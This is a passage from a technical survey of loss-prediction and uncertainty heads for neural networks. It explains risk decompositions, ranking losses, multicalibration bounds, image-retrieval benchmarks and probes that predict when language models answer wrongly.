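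The module correctly ordered pairs of test images by loss 91% of the time on CIFAR-10, about 75% for pose estimation and about 70% for object detection. For pose estimation, its predictions correlated with the actual loss at 0.68, compared with 0.45 for entropy. When Yoo and Kweon trained the module with squared error instead, it ranked images less accurately, and active learning with it did worse than with the older methods.

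### The target of squared-error training

Squared error has the advantage that one can work out exactly what the head should predict. Mucsányi and colleagues use it in their benchmark, with a head $u(x)$ that reads the embedding:

$$L = \ell + \lambda\,(u(x) - \ell)^2, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on the recorded label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the head's own loss. Suppose the same input appears many times with different labels. The average of the second term is then

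$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u - \ell)^2\right] = \left(u - \mathbb{E}[\ell]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\ell)$$

The head can influence only the first part, which is zero when $u$ equals the average loss. That average is the pointwise risk.

If 70% of people label a photo "dog" and 30% label it "wolf", a network that gives dog a probability of 0.9 and wolf 0.1 has a loss of 0.105 when the label is "dog" and 2.303 when it is "wolf". The pointwise risk is the average loss, $0.7 \times 0.105 + 0.3 \times 2.303 = 0.764$. The individual losses have a standard deviation of about 1 around this average, so the head needs many similar photos to learn it.

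Writing $t_c$ for the true probability of label $c$, the risk splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_c t_c \log p_c = \underbrace{-\sum_c t_c \log t_c}_{\text{entropy of the true labels}} + \underbrace{\sum_c t_c \log \frac{t_c}{p_c}}_{\text{divergence of the model}}$$

In the example, the expected loss of $0.76$ is the sum of the label entropy, $0.61$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $0.15$. The entropy is the noise in the labels and would remain even if the network predicted the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, exactly. The divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The entropy of the network's own prediction is only 0.33, lower than the label entropy, because the network is overconfident.

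Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, call the two parts Bayes risk and excess risk. They derive the split for all strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses whose average is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) does the same for regression networks that predict a whole distribution. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also divides the Bayes risk according to the intent behind an input. One part, specification uncertainty, depends only on the data-generating process, so a better model cannot remove it.

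A loss head outputs only the sum of Bayes risk and excess risk, which is a problem for active learning. A very blurred photo has a high expected loss, but the network learns little from its label. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) therefore subtracts an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss.

The definition also assumes that the input has true label probabilities. Kotelevskii and Panov illustrate the difficulty with a pigeon shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" for a pigeon are vague, so a loss head has no clear correct value to predict.

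In regression with squared loss, the pointwise risk is $\sigma^2(x) + b(x)^2$, which is also the target of a variance head. The two heads differ in how their training losses weight errors. If a head predicts 2 where the right value is 1 and 200 where it is 100, the Gaussian NLL penalises both errors equally because its penalty depends on the ratio of the predicted value to the right one. Squared error penalises the second 10,000 times as much, so training a loss head with it mainly corrects the largest absolute errors.

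### When a loss head can improve on class entropy

Class entropy is itself a forecast of the loss. It is the average loss the network would incur if the labels really followed its predicted probabilities. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use it as the baseline that a loss predictor has to beat. For two classes, with $p$ the predicted and $t$ the true probability of dog, the relation between the two is

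$$R = H(p) + (t - p)\,H'(p), \qquad H'(p) = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $R$ is the pointwise risk and $H$ the class entropy. For the photo above, this gives $0.325 + (0.7 - 0.9)(-2.197) = 0.764$. Entropy is therefore a perfect forecast of the loss wherever the predicted probabilities are right, and a loss head can add something only where they are wrong.

Even a perfect loss head may add no information beyond the entropy of the network's prediction. If the network gives dog and wolf a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is 0.69 whichever label comes up, and the entropy is also 0.69. The loss head would therefore predict 0.69 even for a photo that everyone agrees shows a dog, where there is no label noise.

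For two classes, Gollakota and colleagues prove more generally that a loss predictor with access to certain features can clearly beat entropy if and only if those features identify groups of inputs on which the network's probabilities are systematically too high or too low. A network with no such groups is multicalibrated with respect to those features. Since a loss head takes the network's own features as input, a large advantage over entropy at the end of training means the network could use the same features to improve its probabilities.

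A loss head can still be useful if it has information that the network lacked, as when a hospital adds a doctor's observations to a model trained only on X-rays. Gollakota and colleagues also point out that in tasks other than ordinary classification, a network may have no class entropy to compare with the head's prediction.

### Predicting whether the top class is correct

A variant of the loss head predicts the probability that the network's top class is the right one. Mucsányi and colleagues give this head a sigmoid output $h(x)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and train it with

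$$L = \ell - \lambda\left[a \log h(x) + (1-a)\log(1-h(x))\right]$$

where $a$ is 1 if the top class matches the label and 0 otherwise. For repeated labels, the second term is lowest when $h(x)$ equals the share of correct answers. The uncertainty score is $1 - h(x)$, the estimated chance of an error.

The target is again a pointwise risk, but the loss is now 1 for every error, however confident the network was. The next table compares the two risks under three possible predictions for the same photo, which 70% of people label "dog".

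| Predicted dog, wolf | Expected cross-entropy loss | Class entropy | Chance of an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

Overconfidence raises the expected cross-entropy in the top row but not the chance of an error, since "dog" is still the best answer. The bottom row has almost the same expected cross-entropy but more than twice the chance of an error. A user who wants to catch wrong answers therefore has reason to prefer a correctness head, while a loss head suits someone who also cares about misplaced confidence.

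*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result of Gollakota and colleagues to selective classifiers, which can decline to answer. The gap between such a classifier and one that ranks its answers perfectly depends closely on how well the model can predict its own mistakes.

### What a ranking loss gives up

A head trained on pairs of examples does not predict loss on an absolute scale. Adding the same number to all its outputs leaves the training objective unchanged, so an output of 2 does not mean an expected loss of 2. The margin is also the same for every pair, so training pushes for the same minimum gap between predictions whether the true losses are 0.01 and 0.02 or 0.01 and 5.

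Label noise can distort even the order. Suppose photo A is the one from before, with a pointwise risk of 0.76. Everyone labels photo B "dog", and the network gives dog a probability of 0.6, so its loss is always 0.51. A's loss exceeds B's only when A's label is "wolf", which happens 30% of the time. If A's output is higher than B's by $d$, with $d$ between −1 and 1, the average cost of the pair at a margin of 1 is

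$$0.3\,(1 - d) + 0.7\,(1 + d) = 1 + 0.4\,d$$

This is lowest at $d = -1$, which puts A below B although A's expected loss is higher. In a full dataset, each output balances comparisons with many images, but comparisons like this one still favor the wrong order. A ranking head learns which image usually has the larger loss, so it can rank images too low when errors on them are rare but produce large losses.

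In practice, the ranking loss has often been easier to train. Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and colleagues compared the two objectives on about 25,000 photos of skin lesions in *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* (2021). The head trained with squared error predicted roughly the average loss for every image and was of little use on validation data, while the ranking head generalised well. But in the 2023 URL benchmark, a loss head trained with squared error performed well on two kinds of image network.

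### The conflict between the two heads

When a loss head and a classifier train together, both change the backbone. According to Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, each can make the other worse. They observed the conflict while fine-tuning a vision transformer, ViT-Base, on ImageNet with the objective

$$L = \ell + \left(u(e(x)) - \mathrm{sg}[\ell]\right)^2$$

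where $e(x)$ is the embedding and sg a stop-gradient. This stop-gradient keeps the network from changing its loss to suit the head's prediction, but the second term can still change the embedding. The earlier implementation avoided the worst of the damage by stopping at about epoch 12. That was no solution for Kirchhof and colleagues, who wanted to train a head on a very large dataset so that others could use it on new images without further training.

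Many other methods have the same difficulty. Kirchhof's thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), reports that 15 of 22 approaches in the URL benchmark showed a trade-off between the quality of the embedding and the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

Kirchhof and colleagues made four changes:

- They put a second stop-gradient on the embedding, so the head receives $\mathrm{sg}[e(x)]$ and cannot affect the backbone.
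- They trained to the end, because the head's performance no longer peaked early.
- They stored the embeddings. Since the head cannot change the backbone, they could freeze a finished network and run each training image through it in advance, including the random crops for all epochs.
- They replaced squared error with the ranking loss, using a margin of 0.1.

The second stop-gradient has the same role as in the faithful method for regression. In the thesis, Kirchhof points out that it is equivalent to training the network, freezing it and then training the head. Kirchhof also tried PCGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients so that they interfere less, but it did not work in preliminary experiments.

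Kirchhof and colleagues use a ranking loss because a later user may want to fine-tune the head on another task, where losses can have a very different scale. Yoo and Kweon's reason, that losses shrink during training, doesn't apply to a frozen network. Kirchhof and colleagues accept uncalibrated outputs because nobody can calibrate a head for a task that is still unknown. Their paper prints the ranking formula with its sign reversed, although the text describes it correctly.

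The effects are reported in Recall@1 and R-AUROC. Recall@1 is the share of images whose nearest neighbour in embedding space has the same class. R-AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score identifies the images whose nearest neighbour has a different class. The ranges show the variation over five training runs.

| Change | Measured effect |
| --- | --- |
| Stored embeddings | Training up to 180 times faster |
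| All four changes together | Recall@1 up by 0.065 ± 0.012, R-AUROC up by 0.021 ± 0.030 |
| Larger training set, ImageNet-21k | R-AUROC up by a further 0.028 ± 0.014 |

The paper doesn't report separate figures for the stop-gradient, the longer training and the ranking loss. But the gain in Recall@1 must come from freezing the backbone, because none of the other changes can affect the embedding. The gain in R-AUROC is smaller than its range, so the results are good evidence that a stop-gradient protects the main network but weak evidence that it produces a better loss head.

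Storing the embeddings made large-scale training feasible. With stored embeddings, training the head of a ViT-Large network for seven epochs of ImageNet-21k took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 18 days without them. The shorter time excludes computing and storing the embeddings, so this method saves the most time when someone trains several heads on the same embeddings.

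Joint training can also help the classifier. When Narayanaswamy and colleagues let their ranking head change the backbone, the classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights each lesion type equally, rose from 73.1% to 77.9% over three runs. Their dataset was small and had few examples of some lesion types, so the extra task may have reduced overfitting. They also used a ranking loss from the start, whereas the conflict Kirchhof and colleagues plotted arose with squared error. No experiment so far has separated the effect of the dataset from that of the objective.

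Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, adapted the method to satellite and aerial images, which can each contain forest, water and buildings at once. They trained networks to name all the types of land cover in an image, froze the networks and trained a ranking head on the resulting losses. Heads trained on ImageNet gave unreliable estimates for these images, even though embeddings from ImageNet networks transferred about as well as those from networks trained on satellite images. Heads trained on satellite and aerial images worked in new places and on new tasks, but did best when a pixel covered about as much ground as in training. Estimates of difficulty seem to transfer less well between kinds of image than embeddings do.

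### Memorised training data

The derivation of the pointwise risk assumes that the network was not trained on these labels. In practice, the head usually learns from the same labels as the network, and a large network can memorise them.

Suppose again that 70% of people would label a photo "dog", and that the recorded label is "dog". A network that has memorised this label may give "dog" a probability of 0.99. The training loss is 0.01, but the pointwise risk is $-0.7 \log 0.99 - 0.3 \log 0.01 = 1.39$. If the recorded and memorised label is "wolf", the training loss is still 0.01 and the risk is 3.23. A head trained with squared error on memorised examples like these would learn to predict a loss near zero for every input, much as a variance head's output collapses towards zero when there are no residuals.

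A ranking loss may be less affected, because it uses the order of the losses however small they are. If photos that are slightly harder to memorise would also be harder for the network had it not trained on them, the order of two losses such as 0.001 and 0.002 is still informative. This could explain how Yoo and Kweon's module ranked test images well although it learned from the network's own training images.

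Random changes to the training images also help, in principle. A network that has memorised a photo of a dog in a field can still have a high loss on a crop that shows only grass. Kirchhof and colleagues used random crops covering as little as 8% of the image, along with mirroring and colour changes.

Stronger alterations didn't help. The average R-AUROC on three new datasets was 0.608 with the standard crops, 0.609 when Kirchhof and colleagues blurred half of the training images, and 0.606 when they covered parts of them with boxes. It fell to 0.575 with CutMix and to 0.552 with MixUp, which blends two images. They suspect that such artificial difficulties don't resemble those in real photos.

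The network cannot have memorised the labels of held-out data, so its losses on that data are realistic. Lahlou and colleagues train a separate error predictor on the main model's held-out losses. When new examples arrive in rounds, as in active learning, this method needs no extra held-out set, because the main model's loss on each new example can be measured before the example joins the training set.

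After the main model trains on an example, its loss on that example usually drops sharply, so the error predictor's target for the same input changes. An error predictor that sees only the input cannot account for the drop. Lahlou and colleagues therefore also give it features that depend on the current training set, such as an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region around the example.

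With a fixed dataset, each held-out example leaves one fewer for training the main network. Jordahn and colleagues also found that their variance heads needed held-out data, and they tested held-out sets as small as 200 examples, about 0.2% of the training data. The best weight penalty depends on the size of the held-out set, so changing that size means choosing the penalty again.

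## Predicted loss compared with class entropy for finding errors

Gollakota and colleagues showed that a loss head can predict the loss clearly better than class entropy does only when the network's probabilities are systematically wrong for some group of inputs. The exact form of their result also limits how large this advantage can be.

### Calibration and multicalibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the labels occur. For example, 80% of the photos it gives a "dog" probability of 0.8 should show dogs. A classifier can be calibrated on average but not for particular kinds of photo. Suppose half of the photos given 0.8 were taken in daylight and half at dusk, and dogs appear in 95% of the daylight photos but only 65% of the dusk photos. Overall, 80% show dogs, so the classifier is calibrated, but 0.8 is too low for the daylight photos and too high for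 the dusk photos.

Multicalibration requires the match to hold within groups as well. Let $y$ be 1 for a dog and 0 for a wolf, let $p(x)$ be the predicted probability of dog, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the features that can define groups. For a family $\mathcal{C}$ of weighting functions, the multicalibration error is

$$\mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C}, p) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left| \mathbb{E}\left[(y - p(x))\, c(\varphi(x))\right] \right|$$

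Each function $c$ gives every input a weight between −1 and 1. One such function equals 1 for dusk photos and 0 for daylight photos. The labels on the dusk photos, which make up half of the total, are lower than the predictions by 0.15 on average, so the error is at least 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075.

How strict the condition is depends on the features in $\varphi(x)$. If $\varphi(x)$ contains only the predicted probability, the condition reduces to ordinary calibration. Adding the input gives standard multicalibration, and Gollakota and colleagues extend the definition to embeddings. A very powerful loss predictor could recompute the network's embedding from the raw input, so access to the embedding mainly helps small heads. Features from outside the network can help a predictor of any size.

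### From a better forecast to a miscalibrated group

The theorem covers two classes and losses between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it needs further conditions on the predicted probabilities. Squared loss, $\ell = (y-p)^2$, is a convenient example. Its version of class entropy is $H(p) = p(1-p)$, the average loss if the labels followed the predicted probabilities. The advantage of a loss head $u$ is the amount by which it reduces the squared error of this forecast:

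$$\mathrm{adv}(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\ell - H(p))^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(\ell - u)^2\right]$$

For the dog photos, a head that can detect the lighting has an advantage.

| | Daylight | Dusk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of dogs | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Predicted probability of dog | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loss forecast from entropy | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual average loss | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The entropy forecast is off by 0.09 in both kinds of light, so a head that outputs 0.07 and 0.25 has an advantage of $0.09^2 = 0.0081$.

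For a family $\mathcal{F}$ of possible heads, the theorem states that

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \max_{u \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{adv}(u) \;\le\; \mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C}, p) \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{u \in \mathcal{F}'} \mathrm{adv}(u)}$$

where the weighting functions in $\mathcal{C}$ have the form $(u - H(p))\,H'(p)$, and $\mathcal{F}'$ also contains blends of each head with the entropy. In the example, the slope $H'(p) = 1 - 2p$ is −0.6, so the weight is 0.054 in daylight and −0.054 at dusk. Multiplying by the label errors of 0.15 and −0.15 gives a multicalibration error of 0.0081, which lies between the two bounds of 0.004 and 0.09.

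The proof applies the earlier relation between risk and entropy to a single label, where it holds for every proper loss:

$$\ell(y, p) = H(p) + (y - p)\,H'(p)$$

The error of the entropy forecast is therefore $(y-p)H'(p)$. Now let $\delta = u - H(p)$ be the difference between the head's forecast and the entropy. Expanding the squares in the definition of the advantage gives

$$\mathrm{adv}(u) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2\right] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)\right]$$

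The expectation on the right is the multicalibration error for the weight $\delta H'(p)$, so a head with an advantage of $\alpha$ identifies a multicalibration failure of at least $\alpha/2$.

Conversely, suppose some function $\delta$ with values between −1 and 1 reveals a failure of size $\beta$. Adding $\beta\delta$ to the entropy forecast gives a head with an advantage of at least $2\beta^2 - \beta^2 = \beta^2$.

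The two bounds are far apart when the multicalibration error is small. An error of 0.1 guarantees a head with an advantage of only 0.01, while no head in $\mathcal{F}$ can have an advantage above 0.2. Loss prediction also misses failures at a probability of 0.5, where the factor $H'(p)$ is zero because the loss is the same for both labels. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing a network with several losses that miss failures at different probabilities.

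This kind of audit can also help repair the network. Once a head has exposed the difference between daylight and dusk, someone can correct the predicted probabilities to 0.95 and 0.65, which removes the head's advantage. Gollakota and colleagues therefore think training should ideally leave a loss head with little advantage, although the head may help during training by showing where the probabilities are wrong.

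Entropy is also easier to adapt to a new loss, because a loss head would have to be retrained. Gollakota and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a single predictor. For every loss in a large family, this predictor's entropy forecasts come close to those of the best loss head.

### How much room trained classifiers leave

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two tables of personal data, one about credit-card defaults and one about a bank's marketing calls. They trained six types of classifier and measured calibration in 13 groups of people in the first table and 15 in the second, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They then gave four types of loss predictor the original features and the predicted probability.

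Loss predictors had a larger advantage when the classifier's worst group was less well calibrated. With naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the loss predictors also did best on the groups with the largest calibration errors. With logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within individual groups. The datasets were small, but the results suggest that a loss head can add almost nothing when ordinary training already produces a well-calibrated classifier.

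In image classifiers, predicted loss has some room to improve on class entropy, though apparently not much. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studies what embeddings can add to the top class probability, another standard score for finding errors. At any given input, small changes in the embedding affect this score along only one direction, so in a vision transformer with 768 dimensions, small changes along the other 767 have no effect on it.

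The top probability already captures most of what a distance in embedding space measures. Shin and Kim compared distances to training images of the predicted class with distances to all training images. Using only the predicted class raised AUROC by 0.056 when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.002 when distance was combined with the top probability. Their explanation is that training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the output layer uses.

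The method removes the 512 directions in which the embeddings vary most, then measures the distance from what is left to similar remainders of training images in the predicted class. Combining this distance with the top probability matched or improved AUROC in 379 of 385 pairings of a network with a shifted dataset. The improvement was larger where the top probability was a poor guide to errors. For two fine-tuned versions of the same vision transformer, it was 0.0042 for the one with the poorer top-probability score and 0.0008 for the other. The method uses distances and trains no loss head, but this pattern is what the theorem suggests.

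### Ranking errors on unseen datasets

The theorem concerns a single distribution of inputs and labels. On a new dataset, both the probabilities and the loss head may have errors that the training data could not correct. The *URL* benchmark takes eleven methods trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and tests them on three new datasets of bird species, car models and products from an online shop.

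The test classes are new, so the classifier cannot predict them and ordinary accuracy does not apply. The benchmark instead counts an image as an error if its nearest neighbour in embedding space belongs to a different class, such as a sparrow whose nearest neighbour is a finch. The benchmark's metric, R-AUROC, is the AUROC for detecting these errors.

A score that is equally high on every new image gets an R-AUROC of 0.5. Kirchhof argues in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* that this is appropriate because uncertainty should differ between images within a completely new dataset. Models with a higher R-AUROC also tended to give uncertainty scores that matched human disagreement more closely on five other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

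Loss prediction reached an average R-AUROC of 0.568, just behind the best method, MCInfoNCE, at 0.569. MCInfoNCE uses no class labels; it pulls together the embeddings of two crops of the same image and predicts how wide a distribution around each embedding should be. The ordinary classifier's entropy did worse, and ensembles also transferred poorly. Loss prediction did best on vision transformers, while MCInfoNCE did best on ResNets.

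All these scores are low. A ResNet trained directly on the test classes reached 0.68 using plain class entropy as its uncertainty score. Entropy therefore did poorly on the new datasets mostly because the classifier had been trained on different classes. Fine-tuning an ordinary classifier on only two to five labelled samples also raised its R-AUROC to about 0.6.

Most models scored above 0.7 on ImageNet, but these scores barely predicted their scores on new datasets (rank correlation 0.09 across models). A simpler test, how often a model gave a cropped ImageNet photo a higher uncertainty than the full photo, was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The benchmark used validation images from the new datasets to choose learning rates and stopping points, so someone without such images might get worse results than those published.

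The ranking of methods changed on equal mixtures of ImageNet and one new dataset, where methods based on class entropy did best. Errors are more common among the new images, so giving all of them higher scores helps a method find errors, even if it ranks the new images poorly against each other. A loss head that ranks errors well within a new dataset may therefore be the weaker choice for a system that sees both kinds of images.

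### Entropy over 21,000 classes

A classifier with more classes is more likely to have some that resemble whatever a new photo shows. Kirchhof and colleagues used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k to compare their loss head with the entropy of the network's roughly 21,000 class probabilities. The table gives the R-AUROC for ImageNet-21k and nine of the twelve unseen datasets.

| Dataset | Loss head | Class entropy |
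| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-21k | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101, everyday objects | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| Bird species | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Online products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| Car models | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |

Across the twelve unseen datasets, the loss head averages 0.652 and the entropy 0.648. The loss head does better on seven datasets and the entropy on five. On the training dataset the two are almost equal, as expected if the classifier has few miscalibrated groups that the head could find in the same embedding.

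The three rows before SVHN are the datasets of the *URL* benchmark. On these, the head averages 0.607 and the entropy 0.584, and both beat the 0.569 of the best method in the benchmark. The comparison is not controlled, because the network and the training set were both larger than in the benchmark. Still, it suggests that entropy did poorly in the benchmark in large part because the classifier had only 1,000 classes.

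Both scores are near chance on SVHN, where errors come from confusing one digit with another. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the loss head works on datasets close enough to ImageNet-21k that the ImageNet-21k classifier is also informative. The head's main advantage over entropy is convenience, since it has fewer than one million parameters, compared with about 17 million in the classifier's output layer.

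Even a moderate R-AUROC can be useful. On Oxford Pets, searching for the most similar photo returned an animal of the wrong breed for 22.8% of queries. When Kirchhof and colleagues rejected the 10% of queries with the highest predicted loss, the error rate among the rest fell to 19.6%. About half of the rejected queries must therefore have returned the wrong breed, more than twice the overall rate. Also removing the most uncertain photos from the database lowered the error rate to 16.3%.

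### Predicting whether a language model will be right

Language models make the comparison harder because the possible answers to a question do not form a fixed list of classes. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a head that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answered each training question 30 times, and the share of correct answers became the head's target. For example, a question with 20 correct answers appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The head reads the last token of the question, before the model has produced an answer, and training adjusts the whole model along with the head.

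The target is a success rate, which may not reflect knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will succeed about three quarters of the time if it picks a number in that range at random.

The next table shows how well the head separated questions that the model usually got right from the others. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and GSM8K consists of math word problems.

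| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The head trained on trivia generalized well to arithmetic but poorly to LAMBADA, where it gave low scores to almost everything. Training on more varied data raised AUROC on GSM8K, which neither training set included, from 0.624 to 0.752. AUROC on new tasks also tended to rise with model size.

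### Semantic entropy as the target

The entropy of a language model's next-token probabilities mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability although they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61. Semantic entropy is the nearest equivalent of class entropy for free text, but it requires sampling about ten answers per question.

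In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. A probe is a small model that reads a network's internal activations without changing them. Theirs is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer that predicts whether semantic entropy is high or low. Training it requires sampled answers but no knowledge of which ones are right. For comparison, they also train an accuracy probe, which has the same form but learns from correctness labels, as a correctness head does.

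On the tasks used for training, the entropy probe and the accuracy probe were about equally good at finding wrong answers. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probe's AUROC ranged from 0.020 below the accuracy probe's to 0.028 above it. On new question-answering tasks, the entropy probe's AUROC was higher in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105. The paper describes the training split inconsistently, as a single task in one place and as all tasks but one in another. Computing semantic entropy from ten sampled answers worked better than either probe.

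Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn facts about the training questions, such as which subjects the model is bad at, that don't help on other tasks. Semantic entropy depends only on the model's own behaviour, so the way activations encode it may be more consistent between tasks. In one test, they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The semantic entropy predicted by their probe also fell, although the probe had not been trained on questions with such passages.

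However, if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, and an entropy probe learns to treat the answer as safe. An accuracy probe could catch the mistake if the activations distinguish a group of questions that the model consistently gets wrong, the language-model counterpart of a miscalibrated group. The similar results on familiar tasks suggest that accuracy probes gained little from detecting such groups, and the results on new tasks suggest that much of what they did learn failed to transfer.

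### Uncertainty heads for longer texts

A long answer can contain both true and false statements, so a single score for the whole text is of limited use. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) score each factual claim separately. Their head is a transformer with about 10 million parameters, attached to a frozen language model. Its inputs are the attention weights from each token to the few tokens before it and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. GPT-4o divided the training texts into claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported.

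The head was trained on biographies written by Mistral 7B and tested on texts about other subjects. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve. On this measure, random guessing scores the share of claims that are unsupported, rather than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC, so the first column is the baseline. Claim-conditioned probability is an untrained score designed to ignore uncertainty that does not affect a claim's truth. The hidden-state probe, an earlier method called SAPLMA, takes the model's activations as input.

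| Subject | Random | Token entropy | Claim-conditioned probability | Hidden-state probe | Uncertainty head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
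| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head scored higher than token entropy on every subject, including the seven that were not in its training data. A head trained on English biographies from another model, Gemma 2 9B, also worked in other languages. It scored 0.54 on Chinese biographies, compared with 0.44 for token entropy and 0.33 for the hidden-state probe. Adding the other subjects to the training data improved results on a new subject by at most 0.02.

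Shelmanov and colleagues attribute much of the head's success to attention. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three epochs, while those that used attention could train for ten without overfitting. In tests on biographies, replacing attention and token probabilities with hidden states lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.582. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) found no such advantage for simpler probes trained and tested on the same dataset, which had an average AUROC of 0.867 with attention features and 0.868 with hidden states. Any benefit from attention may therefore depend on the head's design or appear mainly on new data.

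*ReProbe* (2025) applies a similar idea to mathematical and other multi-step reasoning. Its probe scores each step while a frozen model works on the problem, so a search over several possible steps can continue from the most credible one. The training labels come from a larger model or from the frozen model itself.

Larger changes of task have given much worse results than the move from biographies to books. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that uncertainty probes do well on their training distribution but largely fail outside it. For long answers, probes trained on labels from AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a text agrees with a reference, were all close to chance on new data. Probes looked much more robust when a language model judged correctness in both training and testing. A probe on a middle layer lost less performance on new data than one on the last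 layer.

Shelmanov and colleagues used GPT-4o for both sets of labels, and all their English test prompts asked for texts about well-known people, places, works or events. Either choice could have made transfer look easier than it would be in other settings. According to *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), earlier studies often changed the features, training data, prompts, probe design and test setting together, which makes it hard to tell which change produced an improvement. The conflicting results on new tasks therefore do not yet show which kind of head transfers best.

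## How well the heads measure data noise

A score can identify wrong answers without distinguishing noisy data from a badly fitted model. Testing whether a head measures the noise itself is harder, because it requires knowing how noisy each input is. Most datasets record only one answer per input, which doesn't show how much other answers would vary.

Researchers have three substitutes for the true noise. They can have several people label the same input, then measure how much the labels differ. They can add noise to the data, or degrade a photo so that it carries less information. Or they can use simulations and instruments whose noise follows a known formula.

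Human disagreement is a rough measure of data noise even with many annotators. Suppose 90% of people would label a photo "dog" and 10% "wolf", which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. If ten annotators label each such photo, all ten will choose "dog" for 35% of the photos, giving a measured entropy of zero.

### Disagreement among labellers

Mucsányi and colleagues compared the uncertainty scores of nineteen methods with human disagreement. Five methods add a head of the kind described so far: one adds a loss head, one adds a correctness head, and three are heteroscedastic classifiers. The others include deep ensembles, evidential networks (which predict a distribution over possible class probabilities) and methods based on distances in embedding space. The baseline is an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy, whose uncertainty score, such as class entropy, is computed directly from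 its class probabilities.

On ImageNet, the methods used the same pretrained ResNet-50, and most trained it for 50 more epochs. On CIFAR-10, they used WideResNet 28-10, a wider convolutional network, and usually trained it from scratch for 200 epochs. Each method had five runs with different random seeds. Memory and stability problems ruled out one distance method on ImageNet, leaving eighteen. The networks learned from one label per image, and the multiple labels were used only for evaluation. Mucsányi and colleagues chose the training settings by how well the scores detected errors on validation images, so they did not tune the methods to match human disagreement.

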